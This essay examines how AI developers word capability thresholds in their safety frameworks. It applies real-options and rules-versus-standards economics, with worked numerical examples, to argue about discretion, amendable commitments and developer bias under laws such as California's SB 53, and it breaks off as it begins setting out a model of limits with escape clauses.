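# The real-options case for discretion in AI capability thresholds

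## Capability thresholds and three ways to write them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will add if a model has them. The titles vary (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but the general name is "safety framework." METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework, and four more joined them later. Twelve had done so by the time METR compared the texts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

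Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer promises to have stronger safeguards in place before releasing the model. Developers use evaluations, which are tests and studies of a model's abilities, to judge whether it has reached a threshold. The safeguards might include a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the existing thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had both added the required safeguards and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

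People disagree about how to word these promises. Tests for dangerous abilities are still crude, so a company that commits to a precise threshold today may find next year that the threshold was wrong. Since January 2026, companies can also face financial penalties under California law for breaking such promises. One response is to keep the wording loose until the science improves, but a loose promise is hard to enforce because it is hard to break.

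Thresholds would be easier to draft once a model had the ability in question, but safeguards take time to build. OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology and was already working on protections. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, also requires signatories to look ahead by defining, for each major risk, at least one level of capability that their model has not yet reached.

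Writing a threshold early means describing an ability that nobody has observed, and sometimes leaving the required safeguards unspecified. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "Critical" level above High, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. Sixteen months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was then preparing.

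### One threshold taken apart

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a good specimen, since the company has published most of its working parts.

The *threat* is that biological or chemical terror attacks by non-state groups using known agents become more likely and more frequent. OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

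The *ability* is giving novices enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, help now available from other recent AI models does not raise it. OpenAI set no similar benchmark for "meaningful", and a critic complained in the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the wording leaves it unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

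OpenAI cannot ask novices to build a weapon and count the successes, so it relies on a *proxy*. Automated tests check whether the model can supply sensitive information across five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory problems. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI picks in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The company can then follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written for regulators, OpenAI concedes that some tests can help rule out an ability, but that passing them does not establish that the model has it.

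The *decision-maker* is a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. It reads the test results and can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research. The scores inform this decision but don't settle it, because OpenAI reserves a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The group then recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside experts may advise but don't make the decision.

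The *safeguard* consists of security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard and protections against misuse, which are required before release outside the company. Those protections could include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, or limiting access to people OpenAI trusts. The Safety Advisory Group also judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI added an escape clause, a term that lets a party depart from a commitment in stated circumstances. If another developer releases a model of High ability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction does not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

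The indicative score is the only numerical line between "safe enough" and "not safe enough", and it isn't binding. The binding threshold is a sentence containing the word "meaningful", and the company that wants to release the model has discretion over how to interpret it.

Other developers set different thresholds for the same threat. According to METR, Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training not only to make or obtain such weapons but also to deploy them. Google DeepMind's threshold was based on the additional harm expected, at severe scale, if people with low to medium resources had the model's help. Magic, a smaller developer, based its threshold on whether a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent. A model could therefore cross one developer's threshold but not another's, even if all the testing were accurate.

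### Fixed, standing and amendable

The dispute involves three ways of writing a threshold. A *fixed threshold* is precise, and nobody expects it to change when the evidence improves. A *standing standard* is a lasting but vague commitment, such as keeping risk acceptable, and the developer decides case by case what it means. An *amendable commitment* is as precise as a fixed threshold and binds just as firmly until the developer changes it by a procedure stated in advance. The table shows the biological-weapons threshold in each form. The wordings and the figure of 10 points are invented for illustration.

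| Form | The same threshold in that form | What settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | "If novices with the model score at least 10 percentage points higher on the set planning tasks than novices with 2021 tools, the developer applies its High safeguards before release." | The trial result |
| Standing standard | "The developer releases a model only if the risk that it helps novices make biological weapons is acceptably low." | The developer's judgment at the time |
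| Amendable commitment | The fixed wording, and then: "This figure binds until the board approves another and publishes it with reasons. A new figure applies only to models tested after that date." | The trial result, under the figure in force when testing began |

Suppose a trial comes back at 12 points, and the company's scientists suspect the graders were too generous. Under the fixed threshold, the company applies the safeguards whether or not the scientists are right, and will do the same next time. Under the standing standard, it can instead write a memo explaining why the risk is acceptable. Under the amendable commitment, it applies the safeguards to this model and, if the scientists prove right, changes the figure or the test for later models.

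Published frameworks mix these forms. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative test scores. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has moved a good way towards the standing standard. Where a model could help people with basic training make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that any developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. It says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also acknowledges the drawback that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

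The same policy has a much more precise threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's models would cross it if, for example, they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic has reworded that threshold twice since publishing the rewritten policy in February 2026, so a company can evidently set a precise threshold and still revise it.

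Strictly fixed thresholds are hard to find, since all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include terms for updating them. An argument against thresholds that can never change therefore applies to very little that companies have published. The practical choice is between a vague standard and a precise threshold that can be amended. Much depends on the amendment cost, meaning the time, effort, legal exposure and lost trust involved in changing a written commitment. If it is high enough, an amendable commitment becomes fixed in practice.

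### When the law holds a company to its own words

Legislators have mostly avoided setting capability thresholds themselves. Instead, they have imposed an adherence duty, which legally requires a developer to follow the safety framework it wrote. The leading case is California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. The statute, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act does not prescribe where those thresholds lie or how exact their wording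 must be. A company that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The company may change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

This makes precise wording legally riskier for companies. If a company wrote "10 points" and released the model without the safeguards after the trial found 12, it clearly broke its framework, and the Attorney General needs only the trial report to show it. If the company had written "acceptably low" and done the same, the case would be much harder to prove, because it would depend on whether the company's judgment was defensible. A careful lawyer reviewing a draft framework would therefore remove the number.

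For the smallest company under the full duty, the $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so any deterrent effect probably comes from the lawsuit and the headlines. The law also provides few outside checks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators left out the annual audits by independent assessors that an earlier, vetoed bill had included. Enforcement therefore relies on what companies publish and report, and on what employees disclose under the act's whistleblower protections.

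Both Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by keeping two documents. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy, which may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, when it announced that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework addresses specific legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the novice threshold almost word for word, along with the "holistic judgment". If courts accept the division, a company could make its most precise promises in the voluntary document, which the adherence duty does not cover. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to that document, except for reasonable statements made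 in good faith.

Anthropic's post about SB 53 contains both sides of the dispute. The company welcomed the law because developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew. The post also described the federal law Anthropic had proposed earlier in 2025, which would make safety practices public but would not "lock in" technical methods that might later prove unsuitable.

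### The argument for waiting, and two tests for it

Economists formalize that worry about lock-in as option value, the gain from waiting to learn more before making a choice that is hard to reverse. The real-options argument about capability thresholds is that nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so a precise threshold written now will probably be too high or too low. It will also be hard to change later, particularly once the law holds the developer to the text. On this argument, developers should keep discretion over when safeguards apply and commit to precise thresholds once the science has improved.

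Developers' own experience supports the premise about measurement. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two tests help to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premise.

A threshold can trigger too late, so that a dangerous model is released without safeguards, or too early, so that the developer spends money and filters obstruct legitimate biologists for no gain in safety. Triggering too late is much worse, because a company can remove a needless filter but cannot undo an epidemic. How long an error lasts also matters. A badly set numerical threshold repeats the same mistake until somebody changes it, whereas a developer judging case by case can correct the mistake at the next release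 or make a new one.

The other test is whether an outsider could ever show that the developer had broken its commitment. A trial result and a release date could show this for the 10-point threshold, but it is hard to name any evidence that could for "acceptably low". OpenAI's real threshold is vaguer than its technical vocabulary suggests. When the company released an agent with access to a computer terminal, it stated in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway as a precaution. Under the same wording, it could have chosen not to apply them, and an outsider would have struggled to call that a breach.

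## The economic argument for waiting to fix a threshold

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered natural land that someone wants to develop while its worth is still uncertain. A planner who leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but cannot bring the wilderness back after building. If the planner expects to know more next year, waiting has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because it keeps both choices open until the better information arrives. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should count it.

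Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same point about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often deal with uncertainty by replacing each unknown quantity with its average. Henry proved that this leads them to choose the irreversible course more often than they should, because the calculation leaves out what they could have done with later knowledge.

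A company considering whether to build a factory faces a similar choice. Pindyck (1990) observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is sunk, meaning the company cannot get it back, but that the company can usually delay it while learning more about prices and costs. The right to invest later is called a "real option", by analogy with a financial option to buy a share. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in a 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their option value relates to the one from environmental preservation.

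Waiting has this value only if the decision-maker is uncertain about something that bears on the choice. The choice must also be hard to reverse, since otherwise it would be simpler to choose now and switch later. Finally, there must be an opportunity to learn more, as the OECD notes in discussing cost-benefit analysis. That learning has to come before the choice is due, which for a capability threshold means before a potentially dangerous model arrives.

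In one respect, waiting is easier for the planner in the land example than for an AI developer. The wilderness stays intact while the planner decides, but a developer that waits to write a threshold usually keeps releasing models.

### Sunk costs and lasting harm

Legal scholars have applied the same reasoning to the timing of laws. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, summarize a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues, in which lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that four things hold:

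- The expense of making the rule is sunk.
- The legal environment is becoming more certain.
- The value of having the rule is rising over time.
- The immediate and short-term benefits of the rule are small.

A capability threshold fits the last two conditions well while models are weak. As models approach the dangerous level, the short-term benefit of a threshold is no longer small.

Fagan and Khan add the possibility that a crisis arrives before the rule does. In their model, lawmakers announce a date for a preventive rule, the crisis grows more likely as time passes, and citizens decide how much to spend on precautions that would make the rule work better. For example, residents will stay and repair their houses if they expect a sea wall soon, but will leave if they expect it only after the flood. Because citizens take fewer precautions the later the rule is due, the best date is earlier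 than it would be if their behavior were fixed. Engineers who build safeguards at an AI company are in a similar position. If a threshold is published a year ahead, they know what to build and by when.

The best theoretical support for vague wording comes from *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Deffains and Obidzinski, 2009), which treats imprecision in a law as a form of flexibility that makes the text more valuable when circumstances change quickly. Lawmakers in a fast-moving field gain by delaying a precise rule until they know more, but they need not delay a vague one as long. By this reasoning, a developer should publish a vague standard now and a precise threshold later. One weakness of the analogy is that courts and agencies usually decide what a vague statute means, whereas a developer decides what its own framework means.

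Environmental economists have also had to account for the fact that waiting can be irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, distinguished two opposing effects. If a government makes power stations install scrubbers and then learns that the pollution was harmless, nobody gets the money back, which is a reason to wait. But if the government waits and then learns that the pollution was harmful, the pollution may stay in the air for decades, which is a reason to act early.

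Pindyck's basic model puts the two together. Emissions add to a stock of pollution, which decays slowly. Each unit of the stock does a certain amount of harm per year, and that amount drifts unpredictably. Society can at any time pay a sunk cost to end the emissions for good. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have it pay as soon as the discounted harm from a continuing unit of emissions equals the cost of ending it. Pindyck showed that the harm should instead reach that level multiplied by

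γ / (γ − 1),

where γ is a number greater than 1 that gets smaller as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the harm and a yearly volatility of 20%, γ works out at 2. Society should then hold off until the harm is twice what ordinary analysis would require.

In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always meant more delay, even when the pollution never decayed, because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while waiting another month adds only one more month of emissions. Pindyck acknowledged that treating every cost of the policy as sunk may be extreme. An earlier model by Charles Kolstad, which Pindyck describes, shows how much the result depends on that assumption. With no sunk costs and permanent pollution, faster learning meant that society should pollute less at the start. With partly sunk costs, the effect of uncertainty could go either way.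 Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, reports that the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one, but re-examined that finding for cases where damage becomes irreversible at a tipping point that society could have avoided.

Another month without safeguards on dangerous AI capabilities usually adds no harm, but occasionally it might allow an epidemic. That resembles a tipping point more than the small, predictable harm that a smokestack adds each month. The costs of safeguards are also easier to recover than the cost of a scrubber, since a company can remove a filter and tighter security remains useful against ordinary thieves. Some of the cost is sunk, since a company may never recover the sales it loses to a competitor by delaying a release. But the assumptions that make uncertainty favor delay in Pindyck's models mostly don't hold for AI safeguards.

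### A threshold at 40 or 80

An example with invented numbers shows how much waiting could be worth. Suppose models become dangerous at a certain score on a biology test, and scientists think this score is equally likely to be 40 or 80. If the developer sets the threshold too high, it will release dangerous models without safeguards, for a loss of 100. If it sets the threshold too low, it will put needless safeguards on harmless models, for a loss of 20.

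| | Danger begins at 40 | Danger begins at 80 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at 40 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Threshold fixed at 80 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A fair decider counts the full loss to everyone from both errors. If they had to fix the threshold permanently today, they would set it at 40 and accept an average loss of 10. A perfect study that later revealed the true score would reduce that loss to zero, so the right to wait for it is worth 10, which is the most any study could make waiting worth.

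Actual studies make mistakes. Suppose that a later study points to the right score with probability *q*. If it points to 40, the decider leaves the threshold at 40. If it points to 80, raising the threshold has an expected cost of 100(1 − *q*), because the study may be wrong, while leaving it at 40 has an expected cost of 20*q*. Raising it is better only when

100(1 − *q*) < 20*q*, which means *q* > 5/6.

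The study has to be right more than about 83% of the time before a fair decider would act on it.

A study with *q* = 0.9 clears that bar. Half the time it points to 80, the decider raises the threshold, and the expected cost is 10. The other half it points to 40, the decider keeps the threshold there, and the expected cost is 2. The average cost is 6, so waiting for the study saves 4. At *q* = 0.8 the study is right four times out of five, but the decider would keep the threshold at 40 whatever it found. The average cost therefore stays at 10, and waiting is worth nothing.

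The study must be more accurate when releasing a dangerous model would do more harm. With even odds at the start, *q* has to exceed the loss from a threshold that is too high, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from a threshold that is too low. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the study must be right more than 98% of the time. People who worry most about catastrophe should therefore be the hardest to persuade that a somewhat better test justifies loosening a threshold.

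The result also depends on the assumption of even odds. Suppose scientists already think that 80 is four times as likely as 40. The fair decider would still choose 40 today, but the choice is now close, with an average cost of 16 against 20 for choosing 80. A study with *q* = 0.8 would cut the average cost from 16 to 7.2. So the case for waiting is stronger when experts already suspect that a cautious threshold is too cautious than when they have no idea.

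None of this counts the models that a developer releases while it waits. Suppose each of those models scores 60 and the developer applies no safeguards until the science is settled. Each release then has an average cost of 50, compared with 10 under a threshold of 40. Perfect knowledge afterwards saves 10 per release relative to that threshold, so the developer would need four releases with perfect knowledge to make up for each unprotected one. If it keeps a provisional threshold of 40 in the meantime, the average cost is 10 per release until the study arrives and zero afterwards, which is better than either fixing 40 forever or having no threshold while it waits.

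Immature science therefore supports waiting only if it will become reliable enough to change the decision before many models fall in the doubtful range. Judging whether tests of dangerous capabilities are improving that quickly requires the measurement studies. The poor quality of today's tests doesn't settle the question, because they may not improve.

### Waiting to regulate and waiting to deploy

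Most people who have applied option reasoning to AI have asked when governments should act, and they disagree about what should wait.

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that legislators should wait before adding new AI rules. Rinehart says regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, so the value of a new rule should include its effect on their future flexibility. Rinehart answers the charge that waiting is reckless by arguing that many existing laws already apply to AI. Rinehart counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, and also cites consumer protection and the power to recall products. On existential risks, Rinehart writes that "detection is more important than prevention", which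 is hard to defend for an engineered epidemic.

Rinehart also concedes that when a regulator keeps its options open, companies can't tell what rules they will face. If a developer keeps its own options open on a threshold, the uncertainty falls on everyone else.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* argues more generally that agencies should use the method extensively. A 2023 draft of the US government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis had suggested it for "some situations", such as rules on endangered species. The center wanted agencies to consider uncertainty, timing and irreversibility, meaning how easily an agency could revoke a regulation. That is only one of the two kinds of irreversibility that Pindyck weighed.

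Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term, but they expect it to take years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. A government that began only once the danger was obvious would have few options left. They therefore want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, including reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and testing. In the example, this corresponds to spending to raise *q* and bring the study forward.

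Winter and Bullock also give an example of a threshold that soon became outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the figure would have taken a new bill and many months. Winter and Bullock object that the number was hard to change, and they would have had a regulatory agency set the definition and update it regularly. That would keep the definition precise while making it easier to amend. The figure was also wrong in the dangerous direction, because it would have left out a capable model.

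Gibson and Tang, of Harvard's Kennedy School, lean more toward caution. They describe AI regulation as an investment with built-in options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, and they want policymakers to monitor the results and reopen decisions when new information arrives. But because the harm could be near-existential, they think it reasonable to err on the side of caution when designing the rules. They treat flexibility as a feature of the rules governments adopt, so it is no general reason to have fewer rules.

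The most detailed economic model reverses Rinehart's conclusion. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) argues that adoption of the new technology should wait. It models an economy with many sectors that can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one, and it becomes worthwhile to use the new technology in sectors where the possible damage is greater.

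Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the technology leads to disaster, an average wait of 20 years before such a disaster occurs, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. On those assumptions, the estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. The best path starts slowly and takes about 40 years to reach adoption in every sector. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. These numbers are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values, but only the direction of the result matters here. Society cannot undo the deployment of a dangerous technology, so the option value comes from holding off deployment, and a threshold that requires safeguards before release helps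 to preserve it.

The model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and this assumption favors delay. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces this "lab learning" with learning by doing, in which harms show up only in real use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4 per period. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if full use reveals the truth and society can withdraw a harmful technology, the second period brings an average gain of 0.7, so adopting immediately is worth a total of 0.5. If society cannot withdraw it, full adoption loses an average of 0.2 in each period.

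Gans's point is serious for everyday harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which are the paper's main subject and which people can often notice and respond to. The point applies poorly to the harms that capability thresholds address, because learning by doing about biological weapons would mean learning from an attack. Developers can evaluate a model for those dangers before releasing it. They learn about them mostly in the lab, so a threshold that delays release doesn't cut off much of the evidence needed to improve the threshold.

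### When the developer does the waiting

A legislature can leave a question alone, and existing law, courts and agencies will deal with it in the meantime. A developer with a finished model, however, has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. If the developer has no written threshold, somebody in the company still decides whether the model is too dangerous, and that decision sets a threshold in practice. The company therefore makes this choice even if it waits to write a threshold, and waiting only delays when outsiders can see how it chooses.

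A developer can also reverse a mistake more easily than Congress can. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a federal mistake could last for years. Anthropic's rewordings showed that a developer can amend its framework much faster. Waiting is valuable for Congress because its laws are hard to undo, and this reason to wait is much weaker for a company.

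The developer also controls much of the learning. Legislators mostly wait for other people's research, whereas a developer decides how much to spend on evaluations and which results to publish. If it promises to commit to a threshold once the science is ready, it has considerable influence over when that happens. A company that earns money from releases and bears only part of the harm is also not the fair decision-maker that the example assumed.

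Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, studied how a regulator should treat a firm that learns more than the regulator does and is more willing to take risks. The regulator cannot see what the firm has learned, so they looked for the policy that performs best even if the firm learns in the most unhelpful way. They found that the regulator should let the firm develop the technology freely up to a hard limit, and should move the limit up or down as its own evidence changes. The hard limit protects against a firm that grows steadily more confident when no disaster happens and keeps going, although a more cautious party with the same evidence would have stopped. In the worst case, this kind of learning leaves the public worse off than if the firm had learned nothing.

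The regulator in their model learns as the technology develops, just as the real-options argument says developers should. Its best response is still to set a definite limit at every moment, which looks much more like an amendable commitment than a standing standard. But a developer that writes its own framework has no outside regulator to move the limit.

### Whether an if-then threshold is already an option

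One could object that a capability threshold already keeps the developer's options open, because it is an if-then promise that requires little of the developer until the evidence arrives. Winter and Bullock, who warn against writing rigid rules too early, name if-then commitments among the ways to make AI rules more flexible.

The example supports the objection up to a point. A model that scores 30 is below both candidate thresholds, so a developer loses nothing by having written down 40. A model that scores 90 needs safeguards under either threshold. The choice between 40 and 80 matters only for a model that scores between them. If there is a one-in-ten chance that such a model arrives before the better study, the expected loss from having written down 40 is 1 instead of 10.

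Leaving the threshold unwritten doesn't avoid even that. If a model scores 60 before the study is ready, the developer must still decide with the same limited knowledge. A fair decider would compare 10 with 50 and apply the safeguards, exactly as the written threshold requires. If the study arrives first, the developer can change the number before it affects a release. As long as the threshold is easy to change, a fair decider loses nothing by writing it down early.

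Pindyck's models also give a precise trigger for ending the wait. Society should act when the harm reaches a particular level, which one can calculate in advance. Greater uncertainty raises that level but doesn't leave the decision to later judgment. A developer that took this literally would publish a threshold higher than a simple comparison of costs would suggest. It would then have to defend that number in public, given how poorly Pindyck's assumptions fit catastrophic misuse.

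The objection has limits, because some of the costs of an if-then commitment come well before the "if". The developer has to test its models often enough to notice when one crosses the threshold and build safeguards ahead of time, as OpenAI did before its models reached the High level in biology. That work costs money, and some of it will turn out to be unnecessary. But a developer that sincerely meant to protect against dangerous models under a vague standard would have to do the same work, so leaving the threshold vague avoids these costs only if the developer prepares less.

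A more serious difficulty is that the test itself may be the wrong one. The example assumed that danger depends on the biology score and that only the number was in doubt. SB 1047 measured training cost, and a better figure in dollars would still have been a poor guide to what a model could do. A threshold tied to the wrong measure may never trigger, which makes it seem to impose little burden but also makes it dangerous. The best reason to have a standing general promise is that it can cover a danger nobody thought to test for. It can do that just as well alongside a precise threshold, so this is a reason to keep both.

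## What happens when the party with discretion has a stake

The right to decide later is valuable to whoever holds it, but it can harm everyone else if the holder bears only part of the damage from a mistake. The example with thresholds at 40 and 80 can show how large that harm might be.

Suppose the developer decides what to do about a model that scores 60, after a study that is right 90% of the time. Safeguards cost the developer 20 in lost sales, even if the model turns out to need them. If it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, society loses 100, but the developer bears only a tenth of that, through lawsuits and lost customers. When the study points to 40, applying the safeguards costs the developer 20, while leaving them off costs it an average of

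100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9.

The developer therefore leaves them off, and it does the same when the study points to 80. Compared with a threshold fixed at 40, discretion cuts the developer's average cost from 20 to 5 and raises society's average loss from 10 to 50.

A company makes better decisions when it bears more of the harm. If its share is *s*, it follows a study that points to 40 as long as 90*s* is more than 20, so its share must be above about 22%. Above that level it makes the same choices as a fair decider, so having a stake doesn't always lead to bad decisions. But the necessary share rises as the evidence gets weaker, to 33% if the study is right only 60% of the time and 40% if there is no study. Supporters of discretion justify it by citing unreliable measurement, but unreliable measurement also gives the developer's own interests more influence over the result.

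### Deciding the content early or late

Legal economists have an established account of when laws should be precise. It distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is decided afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules cost more to make, because lawmakers have to work out their content in advance, while standards cost more to use, because lawyers have to predict what the law will mean and officials have to work it out when they apply it.

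Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper therefore depends on the number of cases. If a rule costs *R* more to write, and a standard costs *S* more to apply in each case, the rule is cheaper over *n* cases when *nS* is greater than *R*. This favors rules for common situations and standards for rare ones. A developer releases only a few of its most capable models each year, so a standard could be cheaper if these were the only costs.

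Kaplow's other factor favors precision. When people can find out how a rule applies to them more easily than how a standard does, they are more likely to follow the rule. An engineer who knows the number can check a model against it during training, while one given the standard "acceptably low" has to guess what the company's leaders will decide.

Kaplow also separated when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. When a rule catches harmless conduct and misses harmful conduct, a common objection to rules, the problem may be that the rule is too simple, and lawmakers can write a more detailed one in advance. For example, if a single biology score misclassifies some models, a developer can require a second test and still publish both cutoffs before it trains the model.

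The argument so far concerns the effort of finding the right answer. It largely leaves out the possibility that the decider would prefer a different answer, which is the main difficulty with a standing standard, since the developer judges its own conduct.

### How much freedom to give a biased expert

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies what to do when the person who knows the facts is also biased. In its main case, someone will be tempted to spend too much next year but will also know more by then about what they need. Taking away every choice would waste that knowledge, while leaving every choice open would let them overspend. The paper applies the same mathematics to a government that likes public spending more than its citizens do, which is closer to the position of an AI developer.

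In that version, citizens want to maximize

θU(*g*) + W(*c*),

where *g* is public spending, *c* is private consumption, and the two together cannot exceed the country's resources. U and W measure the benefit from each. The number θ is the current value of public spending, and it might be high in a recession. Only the government observes θ, and it maximizes

(1/β)θU(*g*) + W(*c*),

where β is less than 1. A lower β means a stronger bias towards spending. Citizens cannot pay the government to behave better. All they can do is write a constitution that rules out some choices before anyone knows θ.

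Amador and colleagues found that the constitution should always limit spending. The best constitution is a simple cap, with the government free to choose anything below it, if F(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the point where the cap starts to bind. Here F(θ) is the probability that the value of spending is below θ, and *f* is the corresponding density. Many common distributions satisfy this condition.

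The reason for a cap is that at the highest values of θ, a biased government would spend more than citizens would want in any circumstances. No fact it might have learned could justify that much, so freedom at the top is worthless to the citizens. The best cap is somewhat lower still. It starts to bind at a value θ* for which

θ*/β = the average θ among all cases at or above θ*.

In other words, the cap allows the amount of spending that would be right for the average case it restricts.

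The case for discretion weakens quickly as bias grows. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, then θ* is 1.5β/(2 − β). A government with no bias needs no cap. If it overvalues spending by 25%, β is 0.8 and θ* is 1, so the cap binds in half of all cases. If it values spending twice as much as the citizens do, θ* is 0.5, so the cap always binds and the government has no discretion.

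The model also gives some support to discretion, because freedom to respond to the facts is worth more when the facts vary more. If θ ranged only from 0.75 to 1.25, the government with the 25% bias would be free in a sixth of cases instead of half. By this reasoning, a field as unsettled as AI might seem to call for a lot of freedom.

However, the government in the model knows θ when it acts, and its freedom is valuable because the constitution's drafters lacked that knowledge. The real-options argument assumes that nobody, including the developer, can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous has little private knowledge to use, but it still has its bias. If the developer does know considerably more than outsiders, the argument for flexibility gets stronger, but the claim that measurement is too poor for a threshold gets weaker.

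Ambrus and Egorov later qualified this result in a correction, *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best arrangement can include what economists call money burning, which means imposing a loss that benefits nobody. This can be useful because people will accept the loss only when they have a strong reason to. A tedious amendment procedure could help in the same way, even if nobody learned anything from the paperwork.

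### A limit with an escape clause

Amador and colleagues assumed that nobody could check what the government claimed to know. Halac and Yared's *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2020) allows for checking at a cost. In its model, a principal sets the rules, and an agent knows the facts and wants a higher action than the principal does, as when a division manager wants a bigger budget than headquarters does. If checking costs little enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent either chooses freely up to the limit or asks for an audit and gets whatever the facts justify.

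The earlier working paper, Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, sets out the rule in full. Write γ for the facts, with a higher γ justifying a higher action, and φ for the cost to the principal of an audit that reveals γ exactly. The rule has two cutoffs:

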